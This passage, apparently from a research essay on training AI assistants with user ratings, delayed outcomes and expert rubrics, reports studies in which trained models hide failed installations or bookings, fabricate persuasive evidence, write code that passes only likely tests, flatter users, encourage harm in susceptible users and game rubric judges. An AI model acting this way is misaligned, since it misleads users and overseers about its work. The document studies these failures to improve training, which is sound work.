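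Calculus professors whose students did well in the introductory course received better ratings. But on average, students of those professors and of highly rated professors did worse in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for student ratings and seventh for results in the introductory course. Professors had advance copies of the exam, so some may have taught what it tested instead of building lasting understanding.

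The ratings came after an outcome, but it was the wrong one. The same can happen in tutoring, where a student who gets full marks on tonight's homework will probably approve of an assistant that did most of the thinking. It would be better to ask for the rating after the next test, which the student takes without the assistant, and better still to use the test score itself.

### How long to wait

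How long to wait before asking for a rating depends on when good and bad answers start to produce different results. Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap dripping. An hour after the repair, the tap might be dry in 95% of cases where the advice was right and in 60% where it was wrong, because tightening almost any part can stop a drip for a while. By the earlier rule for outcomes, a dry tap then multiplies the odds that the advice was right by about 1.6 (95/60). If the figures after two weeks are 93% and 10%, a dry tap multiplies those odds by 9.3. Waiting five years would be of little use, because even a correctly fitted washer may have worn out by then.

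Liang and colleagues give a bound on what a rater can miss by stopping early. Suppose each week's results matter a fraction γ as much as those of the week before. After n weeks, the results still to come can account for at most a share

γⁿ

of the largest possible difference between two answers. If γ is 0.9, the share is 35% after ten weeks and 4% after thirty. The bound is no help with a will, where almost everything that matters happens at the end.

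| Task | Too early | A better time | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | At the end of the chat | After delivery, before the deadline for returns | Kept or returned, and why |
| Restaurant recommendation | Before the booking | The next morning | Whether the user went, and how the food was |
| Script for a weekly task | After the first run | After several weeks | Whether it still runs, and any repairs |
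| Tutoring | After the homework | After the next test | The score without the assistant's help |

By the time a late rating arrives, the company may have replaced the model that gave the answer. The company can still use the rating to train a reward model, but newer models make different mistakes, so old ratings gradually become less useful.

### Connecting a result to an answer

A user asked to rate an answer two weeks after getting it may not remember it. The company should show the original answer, then ask whether the user followed it, what happened, and how good the answer was, in that order. A user who has just typed "the tap is still dripping" is less likely to rate the advice on its friendly tone.

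If the user did not follow the advice, the outcome is little evidence of whether the advice was good. But dropping these cases would bias the data, because people are more likely to ignore advice when they can see that it is wrong. The company should keep users' reasons for ignoring advice, and treat a reason like "I noticed it was the wrong kind of tap" as a correction.

Some outcomes have too many causes to trace one result to one answer. A company can still compare two versions of its assistant by randomly assigning users to them, as METR did with tasks. In the earlier cold remedy example, one person's recovery was no evidence that the remedy worked. But if 95% of one version's users recover within ten days and 93% of the other's do, about 2,200 users in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference, if they all report back. The comparison shows which version gives better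 advice on average, but not which of its answers were wrong. It is suitable only when both versions are safe to offer.

### Who does not report back

As with voluntary thumbs ratings, the users who report back may differ from the rest. Someone whose repair failed may have called a plumber and stopped using the assistant. Suppose 40% of users reply and 90% of them report success. The true success rate could be anywhere from 36%, if every silent user failed, to 96%, if every silent user succeeded. If the company instead pays a small random sample to reply, gets answers from 90% of them, and 85% of those report success, the true rate for that sample lies between about 77% and 87%. A few hundred replies collected this way can therefore give a better estimate of the success rate than a hundred thousand voluntary ones.

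METR's second experiment shows that paying people does not always solve the problem. Participants received $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first experiment, and METR thinks the lower rate made the selection worse. But pay was not the only reason people withheld tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Users might similarly agree to report on recipes but not on a dispute with their employer.

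Carrell and West avoided most of this difficulty because the later courses were compulsory and the academy kept the grades. An AI company rarely has that much control, but with the user's permission it can sometimes use records that already exist. A shop has a record of which televisions were returned, and a code repository's history shows which lines someone later had to repair. Such records also include people who would never answer a survey.

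### When a simulated outcome is good enough

Simulation avoids the waiting and the missing replies, and it spares real people the consequences of bad advice. It is reasonable when the facts that decide the outcome are already recorded, as with product features, opening hours or train times. The simulator should have those facts but not the conversation. When running a program can produce the real outcome, such as whether a script crashes, the team should run the program instead of having a model predict the result.

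For anything less clear-cut, the team should first test the simulator on a few hundred past answers whose real outcomes it knows. The simulator generates outcomes for these answers without seeing the real ones. One group of raters then judges the answers after seeing the simulated outcomes, and another group judges them after seeing the real ones. If the first group approves many more of the wrong answers than the second, the simulator is not ready. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the assistant, because training will tend to push the assistant toward answers whose outcomes the simulator gets wrong.

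A simulator can only base outcomes on the information it has. It may have a restaurant's menu and prices but no information about whether this customer will enjoy the soup. The problem is more serious when the simulator and the assistant learned from the same sources. If both learned the false claim that two drugs are safe together, the simulator will generate a healthy patient, and the rater will approve the assistant's wrong answer.

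## Tasks the user can never check: what training on ratings does

Most people who ask an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable never find out if the answer was right, unlike someone who follows advice on fixing a tap and sees that it still drips. Their ratings can only reflect what they believe about the answer, however long the company waits to collect them. Theory explains fairly clearly how training on these ratings goes wrong when the beliefs are mistaken. There is less evidence from experiments with people, and the best-known experiment is disputed.

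### Scoring what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training in which the assistant sees everything relevant and the raters see only part of it. Let s stand for what actually happened, G(s) for how good that was for the user, and o for the part that the rater saw. B(s|o) is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o. The rater then values what they saw at

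Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

which is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. When raters compare two results, they choose between these averages, with the random slips that the Bradley-Terry formula allows for. An ordinary reward model fitted to enough of these choices learns, apart from a constant,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o(s)) × G(s′)

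where o(s) is what the rater sees when s happens, and the sum covers every s′ that the rater considers possible. Training then favours the assistant with the highest average G_obs, although the developer wanted the highest average G. Two outcomes that look the same to the rater get the same score, even if one is a success and the other a disaster.

Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate an assistant's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. For any assistant,

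average G_obs = average G + E⁺ − E⁻

If training selects an assistant that looks better to raters than the one that would serve users best, but is really worse, then by the formula its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ must be lower, or both. This is the paper's main theorem. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the assistant looks better and raters overestimate it more, and overjustification when raters underestimate it less but users get a worse result.

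Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with childhood chores in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan. In deceptive inflation, a child told to clean the house sweeps the dirt under the couch. In overjustification, the child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it while trying to watch television. Emmons said that the definition of "deceptive" covers anything that trial and error would reinforce because it misleads the rater, and deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the assistant. The assistant therefore doesn't have to plan the deception.

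### A failed installation

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software by typing commands. It can add an instruction that discards any error message, so the log the user reads doesn't show when an installation has failed.

Some invented numbers show why training would favour this. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 to the user, an honest report of failure 0, and a hidden failure −1, because the user goes on to rely on software that isn't there. Suppose also that successful installations normally finish without a message. A user who takes silence to mean success 80% of the time values it at

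0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

so a hidden failure earns 0.6 and an honest report earns 0. If q is the probability that the user gives to success on seeing nothing, silence is worth 2q − 1, and hiding failures pays whenever q is above one half.

The assistant could also print a long report each time an installation works. Suppose reading the report leaves the user 0.1 worse off, and half of all installations work.

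| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Silent when it works, reports failures | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Long report when it works, reports failures | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Silent when it works, hides failures | 0 | 0.6 |
| Long report when it works, hides failures | −0.05 | 0.75 |

The ranking is exactly reversed. Training on this user's ratings would select the assistant that advertises its successes and hides its failures, and the user would be better off without it. This behavior is both overjustification and deceptive inflation.

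A suspicious user does better. If q is 0.3, silence is worth −0.4, so hiding a failure scores below admitting it. Training would then select the assistant that reports everything at length, which leaves the user only 0.05 worse off than the best assistant would.

In Lang and colleagues' own version, a successful installation prints a confirmation, so silence means that the assistant either skipped the step or hid a failure. A failure costs 5 points and hiding it costs a further r. Training then produces an assistant that hides failures if the user's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure, is below

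5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, training rewards concealment unless the user is more than 83% sure that silence is hiding a failure. In the paper's simulations, the assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

By the same arithmetic, bluffing can raise ratings, since a user who asks whether a lease clause is enforceable may take a missing caveat to mean that the law is clear.

More ratings would not fix this. Suppose a working installation and a hidden failure always look alike, and users believe silence means a working installation 80% of the time. A user who values the two outcomes at 1 and −1 will make the same choices as one who values them at 0.75 and 0, because silence is worth 0.6 to both. So even a developer who knew exactly how users interpret silence could not learn from their choices how much they mind a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues tried correcting for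 the user's beliefs in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. The correction led to the best assistant in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that a given outcome always looks the same to the rater. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who weigh every possibility and choose accordingly, apart from random slips. Emmons agreed with Filan that this is generous, since real raters are less consistent. The problem can therefore arise even when raters are careful.

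A more important limit is that the theorem gives the direction in which training goes wrong, if it does, but not how often. Raters whose beliefs were right would cause no trouble. For example, with the assistant that stays silent whether or not the installation works, a user who knew that half of its silences followed failed installations would value silence at 0, its average worth, and would prefer an assistant that reported failures. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, a rater who reasons ideally and knows exactly how the assistant behaves causes no trouble.

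On a credence task, users can't learn that half of the silences are failures, because they never discover the failures. The company could measure and publish the rate, but the next round of training would change it.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes people approve wrong answers more often, using two tasks with known correct answers.

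In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words) and would take around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

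The researchers compared each model before and after training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The false approval rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

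| Task and source of reward | Change in overall approval, in points | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but the false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reading reward and by 18.3 in programming. In each setting, at least 71% of participants made more mistakes with the trained model, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

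The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. For a question about the finances of open-access journals, it made up official-looking statistics, and a participant cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the tests people were likely to try. One of its programs passed every test the participant wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

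When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, rather than training itself.

### The dispute over the training set-up

A replication has since cast doubt on the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to extend the experiment and found that their trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each text to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. A model that guessed on those questions and got all the others right would have scored only about 57%, so training could hardly have taught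 it to be accurate.

The reward model had less information. It received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the argument was correct.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original set-up, they got the original result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the whole text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the assistant reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% over training. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%.)

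To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the full text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text explains most of the gain. But it did not fall as the reward rose, even though both original faults were back. This is hard to reconcile with the critique's summary, which attributes the original pattern entirely to those faults. The older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed.

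Wen's team replied that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. They also said that software for this kind of training commonly shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the earlier experiments it followed gave judges other information.

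The reply seems right that the judge lacks the evidence, but not that the assistant does. A user who asks for a summary of a report they haven't read lacks the evidence to judge it, but the assistant has usually read the report. An assistant that sees only a fragment has to guess, but a developer would normally remove unanswerable questions from the training data.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or retrain with the reward model behind the 24.1-point figure, although that model had the same fault. In the programming experiment, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the experiment with longer texts, so its result is weaker evidence but has not been disproved.

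The experiments with Llama 3.1 leave a gap where a credence task would be.

| | Reward model has the text | Reward model lacks the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant has the text** | Accuracy rises to 72% | Not tried |
| **Assistant has a fragment** | Not tried | Accuracy stays near chance |

The dispute therefore supports a narrower claim than the original paper's title. Ordinary RLHF does not necessarily make a model more misleading, and a judge with the evidence can make it much more accurate. But when neither the judge nor the assistant had the evidence, training rewarded persuasion, and people given three minutes to check approved more of the resulting wrong answers. The critique doesn't undermine that last finding, because the participants did approve those answers. It also can't show that the corrected training would be harmless to people, since a model can become more persuasive while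 its accuracy stays the same or rises.

### When the assistant has the facts and the rater does not

The shopping assistants trained on immediate ratings come closer to the missing case. Only the assistant had the product data, and the simulated customer gave a rating before the product arrived, so the customer could not check the assistant's claims before giving the rating used in training.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what this did to the assistant's claims. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, the data showed that it didn't, and in the third, the data didn't mention the feature. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

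| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant's claim that the product had the feature multiplied the odds that it did by about 7.4 (87.5/11.8). After training, the claim multiplied those odds by only about 1.4 (97.8/67.9), so training on customers' approval had removed most of the information from the assistant's recommendation.

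The assistant had apparently not become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and took the probability it gave each option as a measure of its beliefs. Its claims had diverged from these beliefs much more than the beliefs had diverged from the facts. Teaching such an assistant more about televisions would therefore not stop it from making false claims about them.

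A language model classified the claims. But the comparison avoids the main fault in the reading experiment, because the assistant could have told the truth in every version, even if only by saying that it didn't know.

### Simulated users and a booking that failed

Micah Carroll, who advised the critique, also helped lead an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated ones, then ran another round.

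In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. Over a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had not yet tried to book, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

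This is another form of the hidden installation failure. A real traveller would find out at the airport, after the rating had entered the training data.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues tested whether a minority of users would be protected from a manipulative assistant if most users saw through it or disliked it. In a setting modelled on therapy, users described temptations such as drug use or violence. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

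Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly. The reason is visible in what training maximises:

average approval = 0.98 × approval from most users + 0.02 × approval from susceptible users

If an assistant had to treat everyone alike, a reply that pleased the 2% and repelled the 98% would score badly. But if the conversation contains clues about which group a user belongs to, the assistant can raise its ratings from the 2% without lowering those from the 98%. The small size of the 2% group may slow the learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour scores best. The clues did not have to be explicit, as the result held even when the users' descriptions did not mention gullibility.

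Paid raters are somewhat safer in this respect, because the assistant normally has no information about the person who will grade its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to each one. A product that remembers its users gives the assistant far more information about the person rating it.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. The assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as the original model. These tests average over many prompts, and few if any would resemble a message from a susceptible user.

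### Filters that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

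The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, though none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant steered users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

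The filter could detect false confirmations, so it removed those conversations. It was worse at detecting discouraging remarks, which avoided a thumbs-down almost as well, so those conversations stayed in and training reinforced them. In general, a filter removes the misconduct its judge can detect, and training can still reinforce the rest if users approve of it. The judge, like the user, therefore misses some misconduct, though perhaps less of it.

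In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the assistant learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through. A developer could at least have stopped the training after noticing that the filter was rejecting a growing share of conversations.

The study's users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but doesn't measure how many there are. The researchers also acknowledged that one of the other settings, in which users who took harmful advice were pleased with the results, was unrealistic. However, the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

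### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

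OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of more recent data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

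A signal can have this effect without being bad in itself. Suppose that a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs. If thumbs carry a share b of the total weight, the flattering reply's advantage is

0.5b − 0.2(1 − b) = 0.7b − 0.2

so training favours the frank reply until thumbs make up about 29% of the weight, and the flattering one after that. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show how a model could change character abruptly after a modest adjustment.

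OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the automated evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

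The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault. It measured success by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score better on a test based on their approval. The expert testers were the only check in this account that picked up the problem without depending on what users liked.

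### Why this case shows flattery more than factual error

OpenAI's account of the update doesn't establish that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes a model less accurate. It describes how the model treated people and gives no figures for how often its statements were wrong. Even how much the ratings contributed to the flattery is an estimate, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not report retraining the model without the ratings. The case fits the findings of Sharma and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues that people favour agreement, and shows that this preference can matter in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

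Flattery is also much easier to see than most factual errors. A user who gets extravagant praise for a poor business plan may enjoy it, but anyone else who reads the reply can tell that something is wrong. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. If the same signal had made the model slightly too confident about drug interactions, the ratings would have looked just as good, and there would have been little for anyone to notice so soon.

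The two problems overlap when a user states something false and the assistant agrees. Training on thumbs ratings may well have produced more of these errors, but finding out would require asking both versions of the model a set of questions with known answers.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI still described users' thumbs ratings as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is consistent with the medical study in which unfavourable judgements were more informative. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some models with volunteers first.

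A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* had announced that the company was revising how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users come to regret. It will help less with credence tasks, because someone who never learns that a contract clause is void can remain satisfied with it for years.

Later evidence shows that OpenAI also relies on people other than the user. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's message, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several possible replies. Part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

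These contractors are better placed than the user to notice flattery, because the business plan isn't theirs. They have no such advantage in judging a contract clause. Unless they know the law or have time to look it up, they are in much the same position as the people who had three minutes to check a text that takes 15 minutes to read.

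## Expert raters and rubrics as a replacement for user ratings

A tenant can't tell whether an assistant has read a lease clause correctly, but a housing lawyer usually can by reading the answer. The same question is a credence task for the tenant and a search task for the lawyer, so a developer can replace the tenant's rating with the lawyer's. But training needs scores for far more answers than lawyers could read, so developers ask experts to write rubrics setting out what a good answer must contain, and have a language model score answers against them.

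### From expert judgement to a training score

The team first chooses experts, and a job title is only a rough guide to who will catch mistakes. An English solicitor may miss a mistake about Texas law, and a family doctor may miss one about a rare drug. It is safer to give candidates as much time as the task needs to review some answers with known mistakes, and measure how often they approve them.

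Two or more experts then grade the same answers independently, and the team measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each approve 90% of answers. They would agree 82% of the time even if they approved at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an actual agreement of 86% gives a kappa of only 0.22.

If doctors grade an answer differently because one of them overlooked something, a short discussion will settle it. But they may agree on the facts and still differ over how much risk a patient should take. Hiring more doctors won't resolve that disagreement, because it is partly about values. The team can drop the point from the grading, or reward answers that tell the user about the disagreement.

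Next, the experts turn their judgement into a rubric, a list of separate, weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question.

Experts often find it easier to judge an example than to state a rule. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the investment company Vanguard turns such judgments into a rubric. Experts grade about 100 examples of a model's work, in this case rewritten search queries, and explain each grade. The team turns the explanations into four weighted criteria and has an AI judge apply them. Before training begins, the team compares the judge's scores with expert grades it has held back. A hundred examples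 is a small sample for that comparison. If the judge matched the experts on 90 of them, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 83%.

The AI judge is necessary because training produces too many answers for experts to mark. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical questions and sampled 16 answers to each, so one pass through the data produced about 320,000 answers. An expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would need more than 53,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work.

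This kind of training compares a model's answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. If a model passes a pass-or-fail test 10% of the time, all eight of its attempts at a question will fail in 43% of cases, and the model will learn nothing from them. A rubric that gives partial credit helps because it can still score a nearly correct answer above a poor one.

### Marking one medical answer

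Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that allows for penalties. Let w be the weight of a criterion, and let g be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Then

score = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things the answer should do. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, and an answer earns these points by avoiding the faults. Scores run from 0 to 1.

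Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant replies that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, so the user should ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. It adds that paracetamol is the usual alternative and cannot affect warfarin. This last claim is too strong, because regular use of paracetamol over several days can increase warfarin's effect. The weights below are invented.

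| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen without medical advice | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Names signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| States as certain something the evidence does not support | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The answer scores 11 out of 18, or 0.61. Without the false claim that paracetamol cannot affect warfarin, it would score 15 out of 18, or 0.83, but a user might well prefer the answer with the claim because it is reassuring.

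The last criterion is the hardest to apply, because the judge has to know that the claim is too strong. A physician can make this easier by writing the likely mistake into the rubric, for example "says that paracetamol cannot affect warfarin".

Adding up points also lets good qualities offset a dangerous one. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. An answer that recommended all 780 would still earn 5 points for applying the formula and 3 for using the patient's figures, out of 23. The rubric's only penalty has a weight of 1. (In training, the researchers replaced these numbers with standard weights that made penalties count for more.)

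A team can avoid this by setting the whole score to zero when an answer has certain faults. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang et al., 2026) allows hard limits of this kind, but its limits are checks that a program can run, such as whether an answer keeps to a required format. To catch a dangerous dose, a team would need an expert to define the limit and a judge that applies it reliably.

### HealthBench

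The best-known expert rubrics are in HealthBench, a test of health answers that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The people asking questions include patients and clinicians.

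OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 applies the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's judgements matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors' matched one another's. This is more reassuring for testing than for training. Different doctors make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a large group, but a single AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake, and a model in training can learn to exploit it. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two models that OpenAI reported as outscoring physicians on the test, so it was grading its own answers against theirs.

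A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), physicians wrote a rubric for each case, and the scoring adjusts for length because longer answers can sway an AI judge. The original HealthBench matches credence tasks more closely because it includes people without medical training.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

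Gunjal and colleagues found that a small model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench when trained on rubrics than when trained on an AI judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the final test. It used generated criteria in training and physicians' criteria in the test, but any general weakness in its judgement would have affected both. The same method brought a gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where the answers are known and the score doesn't depend on the judge's grading.

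In a further experiment, the researchers varied what they gave the judge. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |

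The physicians' rubrics and those generated from reference answers did about equally well, so experts may not need to write the criteria themselves. A model may be able to derive them from a good answer. But rubrics generated without a reference answer did hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer itself. Much of the benefit seems to come from the medical knowledge in the reference, whatever form it takes.

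In another comparison, adding penalties for common errors to the generated rubrics made no difference to the model's score, which was 37.2% either way. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes matter. If so, experts' time is probably best spent writing the penalties.

Several 2026 papers describe other ways to generate rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. They reward both models when the verdict matches an existing preference label. Jia and colleagues leave the judge untrained and give it a set of written principles, from which it makes a new rubric for each pair of answers. Experts can correct a mistake by editing the principles. Their system outperformed standard reward models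 and specially trained judges on four benchmarks.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces rubric criteria one at a time and always puts half the weight on the newest. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of answers on each criterion.

| Method | Reported gain | Compared with | How the gain was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench score up to 31% higher | Training on a mark from 1 to 10 | The AI judge used in training, with physicians' criteria |
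| Bansal and colleagues | Up to 6% and 6.7% on two measures of search quality | Training on pass-or-fail rewards | Whether the search found a known answer |
| Xu and colleagues | 4.7% on average | Earlier AI judges | Agreement with existing preference labels |
| Motwani and colleagues, health | 14.6% on HealthBench | The model before training | Physicians' criteria, applied by an AI judge |
| Motwani and colleagues, short stories | Preferred in 70.5% of comparisons | The model before training | Three professional annotators |

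Only the last row uses people's judgement of the trained model's answers, and it concerns fiction, which readers can judge for themselves. The gain at Vanguard also doesn't depend on the AI judge, but it can't be attributed entirely to the experts. The reward included a graded measure of search quality as well as their rubric, and the test used general questions from a public dataset instead of financial ones.

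Motwani and colleagues report that Rubrics as Rewards improved HealthBench scores by 8.3%, compared with 14.6% for their own method. But when they gave the judge separate criteria for each question, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, the gain was 13.5%, so the new method may be only slightly better than the original.

Preference labels are poor training data for credence tasks. If users prefer a confident answer about a lease because they can't tell that it is wrong, a system trained to reproduce their choices may generate a criterion such as "gives a clear and direct answer". This criterion looks like an expert standard, but it contains no more legal knowledge than the users' ratings did.

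### How models game the judge

A rubric score is still a stand-in for quality, and training can raise the score without raising the quality. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways this happens. The judge may credit an answer with something the answer doesn't contain, or the judge may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

To study the judge's mistakes, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini again) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria it checked. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. All three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and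 65% by the end.

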